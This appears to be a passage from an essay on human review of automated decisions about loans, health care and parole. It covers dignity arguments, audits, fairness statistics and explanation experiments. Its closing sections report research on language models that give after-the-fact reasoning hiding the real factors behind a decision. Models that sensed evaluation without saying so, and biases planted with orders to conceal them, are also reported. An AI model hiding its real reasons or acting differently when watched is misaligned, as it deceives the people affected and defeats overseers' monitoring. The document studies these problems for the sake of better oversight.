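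Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, reply to arguments of this kind, which start from how badly humans decide. They object that simple comparisons between humans and machines leave out the special emotional and moral considerations involved in deciding about people. The object formula suggests a further reply. An official who ranks people in a few minutes without listening also treats them as objects. This shows that a human presence is not enough for dignity, but it doesn't follow that a machine would be enough.

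A right to a human decision also need not force anyone to deal with an official. Someone who would rather not discuss their debts with a stranger could choose not to use the right.

Huq's argument about error is a less convincing answer to Taylor. He observes that criminal trials also produce wrongful convictions, and that an error alone does not prove a legal or moral wrong. But a court convicts people only after giving them a chance to answer the charge. Taylor could fairly complain that nobody listened to her before the decision, whatever the overall error rate. An official could have listened to her, corrected the record and rerun the check without overriding the system.

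Finally, attitudes may change. In *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024), the law professor Cary Coglianese suggests that people who now prefer human decisions may in time call for decisions by AI. Huq similarly thinks that what people find dehumanising today may seem merely sensible to their children. Such a change could weaken political support for a new right, but it has less bearing on the moral claim. As Sharkey notes, many societies once accepted slavery, which people now regard as an affront to dignity.

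On balance, Huq makes a good case against human overrides as a way of reducing errors, but he does much less to show that people have no claim to another person's attention when a decision could take away their home or livelihood.

### What a reviewer would have to do

The arguments for a human decision imply several tasks for the reviewer. Asaro's argument requires the reviewer to know the evidence and the different ways to read it, not just the score. Shany and Shereshevsky's requires the reviewer to be able to decide otherwise, including when the rules would allow a refusal. Under Heyns's argument, the person must be able to appeal to the reviewer, so the reviewer has to hear them. The case for a right to a human decision requires the reviewer to give reasons that the applicant can understand and dispute.

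A signature on a recommendation proves none of this. The loan employee can sign "refuse" without opening the file, considering any other result, being able to explain the score or speaking to the applicant. If so, the bank has added a human to the process, but nobody has considered the applicant, and the decision is much the same for her as it would have been without the signature.

Nevada has planned an arrangement that comes close to this. As AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) describes it, an AI tool would read hearing transcripts and evidence in disputes over unemployment benefits and recommend a ruling. A human referee would then either revise the ruling or sign and issue it. The aim was to cut the work from three hours to five minutes. A half-hour hearing at an ordinary speaking pace produces about 4,500 words, which take most people around 18 minutes to read. A referee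 who finished in five minutes would therefore have to rely on the tool's account of what the claimant said. If the referee disagreed with the tool, the state's employment department would investigate the discrepancy, which gives referees an incentive to agree.

The Nevada claimants would at least get a hearing and written reasons, so the plan is better than an unexplained refusal. But the tool would write the reasons, and the person who signed them might never have reasoned about the case.

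Shany and Shereshevsky would disagree with part of this conclusion. They distinguish autonomous weapons from systems that only recommend targets, and argue that a soldier's formal ability to reject a recommendation preserves agency, even if the soldier nearly always defers to the machine. In their view, soldiers under heavy pressure are still responsible for what they do, and the people they target can still hope. By this standard, the Nevada referee, the loan employee and the officers who reportedly spent 20 seconds on each name from Lavender all keep enough choice for dignity. Shany and Shereshevsky stress that such systems may be objectionable on other grounds, such as their accuracy.

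Their own example supports the opposite conclusion. Orwell did not shoot because he saw a man holding up his trousers. An officer who sees only a name on a screen has the same formal power to refuse, but sees nothing that might move them to use it. If dignity includes the hope of a reprieve, that hope depends on somebody learning something about the person. The loan employee who sees only a score is free to make an exception but can't know when to make one.

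How much of a hearing someone needs depends on the decision. Huq notes that some laws fix the relevant facts in advance. If a benefit goes to everyone with an income below a set amount, the official has little discretion, and the claimant mainly needs a chance to show that the income figure is wrong. A bank that may weigh any factor it likes has more reason to hear the applicant. Still, an interview about every small overdraft would be absurd, and a bank could reasonably keep full hearings for refusals that would do serious harm.

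### What an outsider could check

Alvarez-Pallete, Calderón and colleagues (2026), in *Personal Data as a Human Right*, object to systems that reduce people to data points. They propose limits on automation, some of which would apply even if a person nominally consented to lifting them. They also propose checklists, which auditors could inspect, for building dignity into a system's design. An auditor at the bank could find evidence about each of the reviewer's tasks and the content of the letters, but it would have gaps.

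| What dignity may require | What an auditor could check | What the auditor could not see |
|---|---|---|
| No demeaning content | The wording of letters, messages and internal labels | Whether everyone would agree about what demeans |
| Knowledge of the case | Which documents the employee opened, and for how long | Whether the employee thought about them |
| Power to decide otherwise | The employee's written authority, and what happened to colleagues who used theirs | Whether the employee considered using it this time |
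| Reasons | Whether the applicant received specific reasons that fit the file | Whether those reasons led to the decision |
| A hearing | Whether the bank offered one before it decided, and whether its answer dealt with what the applicant said | Whether the person listening was willing to change their mind |

The checks are better at exposing a failure than at confirming success. If the bank decided before it offered a hearing, or if the employee never opened the file, an auditor can be fairly sure that nobody considered the applicant. A clean record is weaker evidence that somebody did, because two employees could ask the same questions, keep the same notes and send the same letter even if one had decided to refuse before picking up the phone.

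## Whether an output can be judged without knowing why it was produced

A refusal letter can show whether a bank was rude to an applicant, but not whether anybody considered her case. People who disagree about human oversight often have different complaints of this kind in mind. Sterz and colleagues want reviewers to know enough about the risk, so for them, whether a reviewer must know why an output was produced depends on that risk. Green doubts that reviewers can reliably spot faulty outputs. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask how a system would behave across many situations, which a single output can't show. Those who think a process can violate dignity may object to an output that has nothing visibly wrong with it. Asking what a person has to know to apply a particular standard resolves some of this disagreement.

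| What the reviewer has to know | Example of a standard | Example of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| The output alone | No insults | A letter calls the applicant feckless |
| Many outputs together | Equal treatment of men and women | The system approves 50% of men and 30% of equally qualified women |
| The reasons behind the output | No discrimination; due consideration | The system refuses somebody because of a postcode that stands in for ethnicity |
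| What happens afterwards | No serious harm | A borrower can keep up the repayments only by falling behind with the rent |

Insults are the simplest case. Knowing why the system wrote "feckless" would not help an employee recognise the insult, although an engineer would need to know to prevent the next one. If colleagues disagree about a phrase, the bank can show it to a range of readers, including people like the applicant. Any remaining disagreement is about the standard, not the system. However, a reviewer can use such standards only if the output has content to judge, and a score of 580 or the word "refuse" has very little.

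### Ten men and ten women a day

Suppose a bank's system approves 50% of men and 30% of women with equal qualifications. The demographic parity ratio is

0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6,

which is far from equal. A reviewer sees ten men's files and ten women's files a day. No single file looks wrong, because the system also refuses half of the qualified men, and a refused woman's file looks just like a refused man's.

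The reviewer might still hope to notice the pattern. On an average day, the system approves five of the men and three of the women. But the numbers vary by chance, and on some days the women do at least as well as the men. To find out how often, one takes each possible number of approved women, *k*, and multiplies the chance of exactly that number by the chance that the system approves *k* men or fewer. For example, the chance that it approves exactly four women is

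210 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7⁶ = 0.200,

where 210 is the number of ways to choose four women out of ten. The chance that it approves four men or fewer is 386 / 1,024 = 0.377. The chance of both is 0.200 × 0.377 = 0.075, or 7.5%. The same calculation for the other numbers gives this table:

| Women approved (*k*) | Chance of exactly *k* women | Chance of *k* men or fewer | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
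| 1 | 12.1% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.3% |
| 3 | 26.7% | 17.2% | 4.6% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 37.7% | 7.5% |
| 5 | 10.3% | 62.3% | 6.4% |
| 6 | 3.7% | 82.8% | 3.0% |
| 7 | 0.9% | 94.5% | 0.9% |
| 8 or more | 0.2% | about 99% | 0.2% |
| Total | | | 24.0% |

On about 24% of days, women get at least as many approvals as men, even though the system heavily favours men.

A day's tally can also suggest a disparity that doesn't exist. If the system approved 40% of both groups, men would still lead by two or more approvals on about 25% of days. Engineers would soon stop listening to a reviewer who reported a problem each time.

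Reviewing more files quickly solves this problem. Over a five-day week, with fifty files from each group, the chance that women do at least as well as men falls to about 2%. Over four weeks, it is well below one in 10,000. Ten reviewers who pooled their files would have strong evidence after one day. But somebody has to keep count, because a reviewer who forgets each file on opening the next has no more evidence after a year. Keeping this count is part of what Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight.

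The bank therefore needs enough outputs, a record of each applicant's sex and a sound measure of their qualifications to tell whether the system treats men and women equally. The applicants in the example were equally qualified by assumption, but in practice someone has to choose how to measure qualifications, and a poor choice can hide unequal treatment.

### Measuring illness by its cost

American health systems used a commercial algorithm to help select patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied its use at a large academic hospital. The algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care in the coming year without taking race into account, and the hospital used this figure as its measure of need. Patients with scores above the 97th percentile qualified automatically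 for the programme, and the hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling other patients above the 55th.

The algorithm treated Black and White patients much alike when judged by costs. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost an average of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But the researchers also had the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, so they could compare the scores with actual health. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8.

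The reason was that Black patients cost about $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers point to barriers such as transport and work, lower trust in the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients. The algorithm predicted costs correctly, but Black patients were more ill than their costs indicated. When the researchers simulated a selection without this gap, the Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

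Doctors reviewed many of these cases one at a time, with extra information from the patients' records. Of the patients who ended up in the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made it 18.3%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each level of score would have made it 26.9%. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests that doctors may not have known that a Black patient's low score could reflect too little past treatment. A doctor who knew this would have had reason to distrust the low scores, but only a comparison across thousands of patients could show how large the problem was.

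That article also cautions that the study covered one algorithm at one hospital. The manufacturer, however, repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients across the country and confirmed the result. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84%. The researchers needed to know what the algorithm predicted and to have a better measure of illness to compare it with, but they did not need to trace its calculations.

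In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer hoped that developers would run basic audits before their products reached patients. Such an audit need not be large. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports a method that identified the less biased measure in health-cost data from 1,024 records. But the health care algorithm would have passed an audit that checked only whether it predicted costs equally well for both racial groups.

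### One refusal, two reasons

Suppose a woman with two unpaid debts applies to two banks. She lives in a district where most people belong to one ethnic minority. The first bank's system refuses anyone with two unpaid debts, while the second's ignores debts and refuses anyone with her postcode. Both systems output "refuse", and an employee at either bank who opened her file would probably assume the debts were the reason.

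At the second bank, the employee would be wrong. The debts might have justified a refusal, but the system would have refused her without them, and it would have lent to someone with the same debts in another part of town. (Postcodes are only one example. In the lending data that Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, prepared for an experiment, having attended a women's college stands in for gender.)

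Finding out which input caused the refusal is not enough. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) observes that people who ask "why?" in such cases want a justification in terms of reasons as well as a causal account. "Your postcode lowered your score" explains what caused the second bank's refusal but does not justify it.

Real systems usually combine many inputs, which makes the reason harder to identify. Imagine a third bank that lends to anyone with at least 600 points. The woman starts with 640, loses 30 for her debts and 30 for her postcode, and ends up with

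640 − 30 − 30 = 580.

Removing either the debts or the postcode from the applicant's score would have given her 610 points and the loan. The bank can therefore tell her truthfully that she would have got the loan if she had paid her debts, and never mention the postcode.

Computer scientists call such a statement a counterfactual explanation, because it describes what would have happened if a fact about the applicant had been different. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) ask whether these explanations give people enough information to demand that a decision be revoked. They are pessimistic about the usual form, in which the organisation chooses what to reveal, and propose letting people test a limited number of changes themselves. The woman could then ask what would have happened if she had lived across the river, and the answer would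 show the 30 points.

This shifts work to the applicant, who has to suspect that her postcode affected the recommendation before she can ask about it. The bank can test this more easily by changing the postcodes in thousands of old files. But if some recommendations change, the bank still has to decide whether there is a good reason for the difference.

### Too complex or too strange

Whether someone can judge an output without knowing why it was produced depends on what kind of understanding they lack. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) distinguishes two problems that people often confuse.

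A model is *inscrutable* if its rules are so numerous, complex and interdependent that nobody can follow them. Selbst and Barocas use a modest test of understanding. A person must be able to work out in their head what the model would do with a given input. The third bank's rule passes because it only requires subtracting 30 from 640. A model with 400 inputs fails if an unpaid debt lowers some applicants' scores, raises others' and makes no difference above a certain income.

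A model is *nonintuitive* if people can see its rule but cannot make sense of it. One company's data suggested that employees who had installed their own web browser stayed longer in their jobs. It would be easy to screen job applicants by this rule, but it is hard to say why it should hold, or whether it would be fair to reject somebody for using the browser that came with their computer.

According to Selbst and Barocas, both the law and the technical work on explanation concentrate on inscrutability, in the hope that people who can see a rule will be able to tell whether it is acceptable. This works when the rule is obviously right or wrong. Researchers found that a model had learned to treat asthma as a sign of lower risk in pneumonia patients. Doctors could see the mistake at once, because hospitals give patients with asthma faster and more intensive care. If the model had treated skin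 cancer as a sign of lower risk, nobody would have known whether the rule was acceptable. One could keep every strange rule that isn't plainly wrong, or discard every one that isn't plainly right, but neither policy shows whether a particular rule is justified. Strange rules are common in machine learning, which is valuable largely because it finds patterns that people would not think of.

Nor is it enough for the rule to predict well. Selbst and Barocas call reliance on accuracy "not normatively adequate", because the law is concerned with more than performance. They argue that anyone who evaluates a system by norms has to know at least:

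- which values and constraints shaped the developers' idea of the problem;
- how these influenced the model;
- how the organisation uses the model's outputs to make decisions.

In credit scoring, one lender may want to minimise defaults, another to maximise profit and a third to reach people other lenders overlook. They will collect different data and may train their models to predict different things. Even with the same prediction, one lender might automatically refuse anyone with more than a 50% risk of default, while a local credit union might ask a loan officer to decide whenever the risk is between 40% and 60%. Selbst and Barocas want developers to document such choices, either in public impact statements or in records that a court can demand.

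The hospital's algorithm supports their case for documentation. A document stating that it predicted costs would have alerted a reader who knew that less money is spent on Black patients than on others with the same needs. Researchers had known this for at least twenty years. But documents record what developers chose, and a system can learn a proxy for ethnicity from the data without anyone choosing it. Its developers could then honestly write that it does not use ethnicity.

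Selbst and Barocas also describe a predatory lender who uses accurate predictions of default to find people in poor communities who are likely to repay, then charges them more than their risk warrants. Anyone who knows of this practice can condemn it without examining the model. So "knowing why" can mean knowing how the system calculated an output or knowing what the organisation is trying to achieve with it. The second is often more important for judging a practice, and far easier to explain to a reviewer. The loan employee will never understand how 400 inputs interact, but could read two pages on what the score predicts, what data it uses and what the bank does with it.

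### Whether a good record is enough

The philosopher Alex John London thinks people demand too much explanation, at least in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. Tests and experience showed that these drugs worked. Convincing explanations have also led doctors to do great harm. Surgeons used to remove as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer, because their theory implied that this would stop the cancer from returning. Trials eventually showed that the theory was false.

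London's argument can be set out like this:

1. Medicine often lacks reliable knowledge of causes, so its explanations are often wrong.
2. Careful testing can show that a treatment or a diagnostic method works even if nobody can explain it.
3. Patients suffer if doctors prefer a less accurate method because they can explain it.
4. So doctors may rely on an opaque system for a particular task if tests show that it performs that task better than the alternatives.

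*The Allure of Simplicity* calls this position reliabilism and says its rationale is consistency, since it holds AI to the same standards of evidence as other medical interventions. *Beyond transparency* (2025) defends the related view that people can trust an algorithm based on external evidence, such as the methods, performance measures and expertise used to make it reliable.

London has a good reply to the asthma example. The model was right that patients with asthma die less often *given the care they usually receive*. It would have misled only a hospital that used it to decide who needed that care, a task nobody had tested it for. The same reply covers the health-cost case. The algorithm predicted costs reliably, and the mistake was to treat this as evidence that it could identify the sickest patients. London would restrict each system to tasks it has passed a test on, so the hospital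 would have had to compare the scores with patients' health. The case therefore doesn't refute reliabilism, but it does show that somebody must first decide what a system should be reliable at, which can't be determined from its past performance.

Once somebody has decided what a norm requires, people can sometimes check outputs against it without knowing how the system works. If equal treatment means equal approval rates for equally qualified men and women, a bank can test for it by comparing those rates. If readers agree on what is insulting, the bank can measure how often its letters are insulting.

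The argument applies less well to standards that concern reasons. Huang and Grote point out that reliability describes a system's overall record, not its individual decisions. They suggest that moral justification requires reliability, since an unreliable system will almost inevitably be unfair, but that it also involves matters such as legitimacy and people's well-being. Suppose tests show that 99% of a bank's refusals rest on legitimate grounds. An applicant whom the bank refused because of her ethnicity still has a complaint against it, even if all its other refusals were legitimate, whereas a patient whom a well-tested drug fails to help has usually just been unlucky.

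*The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) makes a similar distinction. It accepts that if doctors may prescribe drugs whose effects they cannot explain, they could also be justified in relying on a generally reliable black box. But it argues that respecting people requires having reasons for how we treat them, particularly when a decision allocates resources among them. If nobody can follow or evaluate a machine's deliberations, those deliberations arguably cannot serve as such reasons.

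A defender of London could reply that human decisions are often opaque too. A loan officer may refuse someone on a hunch and think of a respectable reason afterwards. This is a fair objection to demanding more transparency from machines than from people, but it does not show that reasons are irrelevant. If a loan officer turned out to have refused one applicant out of prejudice, few people would excuse the refusal because the officer's other decisions were fine.

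*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) argues that users can apply reliabilism to decide whose judgement to follow only if either the system or the human experts are demonstrably more reliable. The paper considers such cases rare and hard to establish. They may become less rare as systems improve, but someone still has to establish which is more reliable for each task, and again after any update that could change the system's performance.

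An experiment could show how far testing can replace knowledge of a system's workings. Researchers could build forty lending systems and hide a proxy for ethnicity in half of them. One group of testers would submit any files they chose and see only the outputs. A second group would also see the models and their design records. If both groups identified the discriminatory systems equally well, London's argument would extend further than Selbst and Barocas allow. If the testers who saw only outputs kept missing proxies they hadn't thought to look for, that would show the value of the design records. But even a perfect result would apply only to discrimination. Finding out whether anyone gave an applicant due consideration requires examining what people did before the decision.

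### Harm that comes later

A loan can pass every check on the day the bank makes it and still ruin the borrower. A reviewer can only predict whether this will happen, and knowing the system's reasons is of limited help. Learning that the system ignored the applicant's rent would warn the reviewer, but a system can also approve a loan for good reasons a month before the borrower loses their job.

The bank can learn more by following borrowers over time if it can compare them with similar people who have no loan. Suppose 80 out of 1,000 borrowers fall behind on their rent within a year, and 50 out of 1,000 similar people without a loan do too. The loans may then account for about 30 of the 80. But the two groups may differ in ways the bank cannot see. A lottery among applicants close to the threshold, for whom the decision is nearly arbitrary anyway, would give a fairer comparison. It would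 also show whether refusals do harm.

London's argument is most convincing here. He wants trials that compare medical AI systems with existing practice and measure results that matter to patients, and a bank could do the same. Such a trial could show that a system does harm even if its reasons look sensible, or that a strange rule is harmless. People would still have to decide which effects count as harm, and whether the good that the other loans do justifies 30 cases of rent arrears.

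A reviewer does not need to wait for a trial if the danger is obvious. If a hospital's chatbot drafts a message telling a patient with type 1 diabetes to stop taking insulin, a nurse who reads it can block it without knowing how the chatbot works or what happened to earlier patients.

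## Whether explanations give reviewers the understanding they lack

Developers have built many tools that produce explanations, meaning information about what led a system to an output. An explanation might show a loan employee, who could not otherwise tell, whether unpaid debts or a postcode led to a refusal. Experiments so far are rather discouraging about whether such tools help reviewers make better decisions.

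### What the tool shows

A common kind of explanation lists the system's inputs and how much each one counted. Take the bank that required 600 points for a loan and took 30 off an applicant's score for her two unpaid debts and 30 for her postcode. If each debt costs 15 points, the tool calculates

2 × (−15) = −30

and draws a red bar of that length beside "unpaid debts" and another beside "postcode". The two bars account for the whole drop from 640 to 580. They describe the system exactly, because it only adds and subtracts.

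Few modern systems are so simple. Suppose a rival bank's system takes off 60 points, but only from people who both have two unpaid debts and live in that district. The applicant again ends up with 580. A tool that removes one input at a time will attribute 60 points to her debts and another 60 to her postcode, although she lost only 60 in total. A tool that splits the 60 evenly will draw the same two bars as at the first bank. Yet somebody with two unpaid debts in another part of town loses 30 points at the first bank and none at the rival, and an employee could not learn this from the bars.

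Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) point out in *Explaining Models* that explanations of complex models often convey something about how a model works without faithfully representing its calculations. Many tools change the inputs and record what happens to the prediction. A fuller description would be longer and more complicated, and earlier research found that length and complexity make people worse at their tasks.

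Dodge and colleagues also compared kinds of explanation by asking 160 online workers to rate the fairness of predictions about whether defendants would reoffend. Some workers saw how the model weighed each factor in general, or how often people in each category reoffended. Others saw an explanation of the particular case, such as that the prediction would have been different had the defendant been white. When race had tipped the prediction, the case-level explanations exposed this better. But the statement about race lowered the ratings only among workers who already considered it unfair to use race. About a third of all the workers thought using race was fair or had no strong view.

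### Gender and women's colleges

A reviewer can recognise unfairness and still go along with it, so Goyal and colleagues measured decisions as well as opinions. They took about 14,000 real loans from Prosper, a website for small loans, and trained simple models to predict whether a borrower would repay on time. American lenders are not allowed to consider gender, so the records did not include it. The researchers invented a gender for each borrower so that 60% of the men and 40% of the women had repaid on time. They also invented a university for each borrower, which for some of the women was a women's college. One kind of model used gender directly, and the other used the university as a proxy for gender.

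The 350 participants, none of them chosen for financial expertise, each judged ten applicants with the model's predictions in front of them. The model always predicted that three of the five men and two of the five women would repay on time, which gives a demographic parity ratio of

0.40 / 0.60 = 0.67.

Participants then answered questions about the model's fairness, received some facts about it and judged ten more applicants. The experiment had three versions:

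- Participants saw each applicant's gender. Between the rounds they learned the model's approval rates for men and women (bias disclosure).
- They saw the university instead. Between the rounds they learned the approval rates and how strongly each university was associated with women or men (bias and correlation disclosure).
- They saw the university and learned the approval rates, but received only a general warning that innocent-looking inputs can stand in for protected ones.

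Each version ran with and without explanations, for six conditions in total. The explanations were bars like those at the first bank. Each bar was exact because the models were simple, but participants saw only five of the fourteen loan features the models used.

The table shows how each kind of information changed the parity ratio of people's decisions. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

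| Information added | Gender shown | University shown |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations, before any disclosure | −0.13* | −0.10* |
| Bias disclosure, no explanations | +0.09 | +0.04 |
| Bias and correlation disclosure, no explanations | not tested | +0.06 |
| Bias disclosure, explanations already shown | +0.09 | +0.10* |
| Bias and correlation disclosure, explanations already shown | not tested | +0.16* |
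| Explanations and bias disclosure, compared with neither | +0.01 | −0.03 |
| Explanations and both disclosures, compared with neither | not tested | +0.03 |

Participants rated the model 0.89 points less fair on a five-point scale when the bars included gender, but their ratings hardly changed when the bars included the university. So explanations exposed the direct bias but not the proxy. Surprisingly, explanations made decisions less fair in both cases. Participants who saw the gender bias followed it more than people who saw no explanation, even though they disapproved of it. Participants predicted on-time repayment for fewer women, by 13 percentage points when they saw gender and 7 when they saw the university, while their predictions for men did not change significantly.

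Participants' comments suggest why. Without explanations, they judged universities by their own impressions. When shown explanations, some took the model's negative weight on a women's college as information about the college, and wrote that the applicant "didn't go to a good college". One participant who had learned of the bias wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to". The effect may also last. Goyal and colleagues cite an experiment on rental housing bids in which explanations led people to make more unfair decisions even after the researchers had removed the model and its explanations.

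Explanations also made participants more accurate, by about four percentage points with gender and two with the university. But the researchers had built the gap between men and women into the repayment records, so marking women down would tend to improve a participant's accuracy. A bank that assessed its reviewers by accuracy alone would conclude that the explanations had worked.

The disclosures did more for fairness, but mainly among participants who had explanations. Without explanations, participants who learned about both the bias and the women's colleges rated the model as less fair, but their decisions did not change significantly. With explanations, the same disclosures raised the parity ratio by 0.16, though much of this gain only made up for the earlier loss. The parity ratio was 0.03 higher for participants who had explanations and both disclosures than for those who had neither,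 and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −0.04 to +0.10.

Even the gain of 0.16 may not be entirely due to the disclosures. Every participant received some disclosure between the rounds and had just answered questions about fairness, so practice or the questions could have contributed. Explanations reduced the benefit of having a person involved but did not eliminate it, since people's decisions were fairer than the model's own predictions in every condition.

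### Explaining the bias instead of the prediction

A bank could show its reviewers a chart of the system's unfairness at the moment they decide. In Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, the setting is parole, and the chart shows how biased the model is overall, against which ethnic group, and how much each input contributes. The measure of bias concerns people to whom the model would deny parole. If 70% of the white candidates among them would have reoffended but only 50% of the Black candidates, the bias is

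0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20,

or 20 percentage points, because the model would more often keep Black candidates in prison without good reason.

The researchers recruited 48 Americans without relevant expertise, half of them Black and half white. Participants granted or denied parole to invented candidates whose criminal histories came from real records. The researchers copied each history across sexes and ethnic groups, so neither sex nor ethnicity predicted the risk of reoffending. Each participant made decisions alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus the chart, in varying order.

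Daish and colleagues compared each participant's accuracy for Black and white candidates. The gap averaged 26.6 percentage points when people decided alone, 16.7 with recommendations and 11.1 with the chart. The gap in parole denial rates between the two groups fell from 27.1 to 14.4 points. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60%. The researchers conclude that the chart made decisions significantly fairer than human judgement alone.

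But the number of decisions differed between the conditions, and this could produce the same pattern. For example, an unprejudiced participant who judges 60% of candidates correctly might see four Black and four white candidates. She might easily get three right in one group and two in the other, a gap of 25 points. With more candidates, chance gaps tend to be smaller. The researchers ignored the direction of each gap so that opposite biases would not cancel out, but this also stops chance differences from cancelling out.

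| Condition | Decisions per person | Average gap by ethnicity | Gap from chance alone at 60% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 26.6 points | about 27 points |
| With recommendations | 16 | 16.7 points | about 19 points |
| With recommendations and chart | 32 | 11.1 points | about 14 points |

Participants with no ethnic bias would have produced roughly these results. Daish and colleagues found in a simulation beforehand that the different numbers of decisions did not matter significantly, but the figures in the table are hard to reconcile with that. The accuracy gap between male and female candidates also fell, from 24.5 to 11.0 points, although the chart concerned only ethnicity. One would expect this if the number of decisions were responsible. Repeating the experiment with equal numbers in every condition would show whether the chart has any effect.

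The chart did not measurably reduce automation bias. Participants agreed with 58.9% of the recommendations without it and 56.6% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.305). This result is weak evidence about real systems because the researchers simulated the recommendations, made exactly half of them correct, and generated the charts with random numbers. Participants therefore gained nothing by following the advice, and a chart that showed high bias gave them no real reason to expect worse advice. They also found the version with the chart harder to use, and correctly identified the direction of the bias only 60% of the time.

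### Reasons in the model's own words

A language model, a system trained to produce text, can write out reasons for its decisions without a separate tool. The bank could give it the whole file and ask it to reason step by step before it answers. The resulting text, called a chain of thought, is much easier to read than a chart, and an employee might assume that it describes how the model reached its decision.

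Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested this assumption on seven language models from 2025. They prepared pairs of applications that differed in one respect, such as the applicant's gender, and counted how often the decision changed. They then used another language model to check whether that difference appeared in the written reasoning as a reason for the decision. They called a factor an unverbalised bias if it shifted decisions significantly but appeared as a reason in no more than 30% of the changed cases.

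One test used 2,500 invented loan applications and varied a sentence about the applicant's religion. Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Its explanations cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases in which the decision changed. In one pair of applications with the same ratio of debt to income, the explanation for the rejection described the debt as an insurmountable problem, while the explanation for the approval described it as a concern that good credit outweighed. An employee who read only one of these explanations would have found a sensible argument about debt.

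All seven models had biases of this kind in at least one of the three tasks (lending, hiring and university admissions). In lending, five models favoured women, by roughly 1.5 to 2.8 points, and three favoured applicants with better English. The unverbalised gender and ethnicity effects consistently favoured women and minorities, although the wording of the test applications may have influenced the direction. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic shift and leave others to judge whether a particular shift is unfair.

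A model can mention a sensitive factor without being open about how it affected the decision. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned applicants' demographics far more often than the other models did, and in lending it sometimes added that they were irrelevant to the decision. An employee cannot tell from such a statement whether it is true. Changing the factor and running the application again is a better test. When the researchers instructed a model to favour or disfavour certain applicants and to hide this in its reasoning, this method caught 85% of the planted biases.

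Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, approached the question from the other side, by measuring bias in the reasoning and in the answers separately. Across five language models and eleven kinds of bias, the correlation between the two was mostly below 0.6. Even a correlation of 0.6 would mean that differences in the reasoning accounted for only

0.6² = 0.36,

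or 36%, of the variation in the answers. Reasoning free of prejudice is therefore weak evidence of an unprejudiced answer, and an answer can be acceptable even if the reasoning is not.

Reading chains of thought has a reasonable defence for tasks so complex that a model can solve them only by writing down intermediate steps, because the text then has to contain at least part of the real work. However, a model may not need written steps to decide on a simple loan file, so it could decide at once and write a respectable argument afterwards. The defence is also becoming weaker for harder tasks. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has likewise found the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of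 GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Reading the activity inside

If the text a model writes is unreliable, researchers can try to examine the model itself. Its internal activity consists of long lists of numbers, and interpretability researchers study what those numbers represent. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand a model's mechanisms fully by breaking it into meaningful components and describing how they work together. A complete account has proved difficult, and Lindsey writes that the team now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, according to Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

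Translating a model's internal activity into ordinary language is proving easier. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which one copy of a language model turns the numbers that make up this activity into a written description, and a second copy tries to recover the numbers from the description alone. The researchers train both copies to make the recovered numbers match the originals. Leaving out something important makes the match worse, so training favors informative descriptions. It does not directly reward them for being true or even readable, but the researchers found that they became more informative during training. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed that it was being evaluated but did not say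 so.

The descriptions can also reveal what a model has inferred about a user, such as their gender or occupation. This could help a bank that removes gender from its files check whether the model has inferred it anyway. But a model can infer an applicant's gender without using it in the decision, so to test whether it did, the bank would still have to change the relevant details and see whether the decision changed.

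Lindsey argues that as written reasoning reveals less, it becomes more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy techniques that directly inspect a model's internal activity. But the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new, that researchers poorly understand their limits, and that some of the most useful ones could become less effective as AI develops.

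A tool can also find faults well without making its user a better reviewer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues showed that AI agents with access to the descriptions were better at investigating a model that the researchers had deliberately made to misbehave. Because the investigators were AI systems, the test did not measure whether a loan employee with the same descriptions would stop more bad refusals. Arcuschin and colleagues tested what their automated search for hidden biases finds, but not what reviewers do with the findings. Goyal and colleagues' results are a reason not to assume that such tools will help reviewers, because people made less fair decisions with the bars even though they were exact and easy to read.

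### Knowing the pattern and correcting the case

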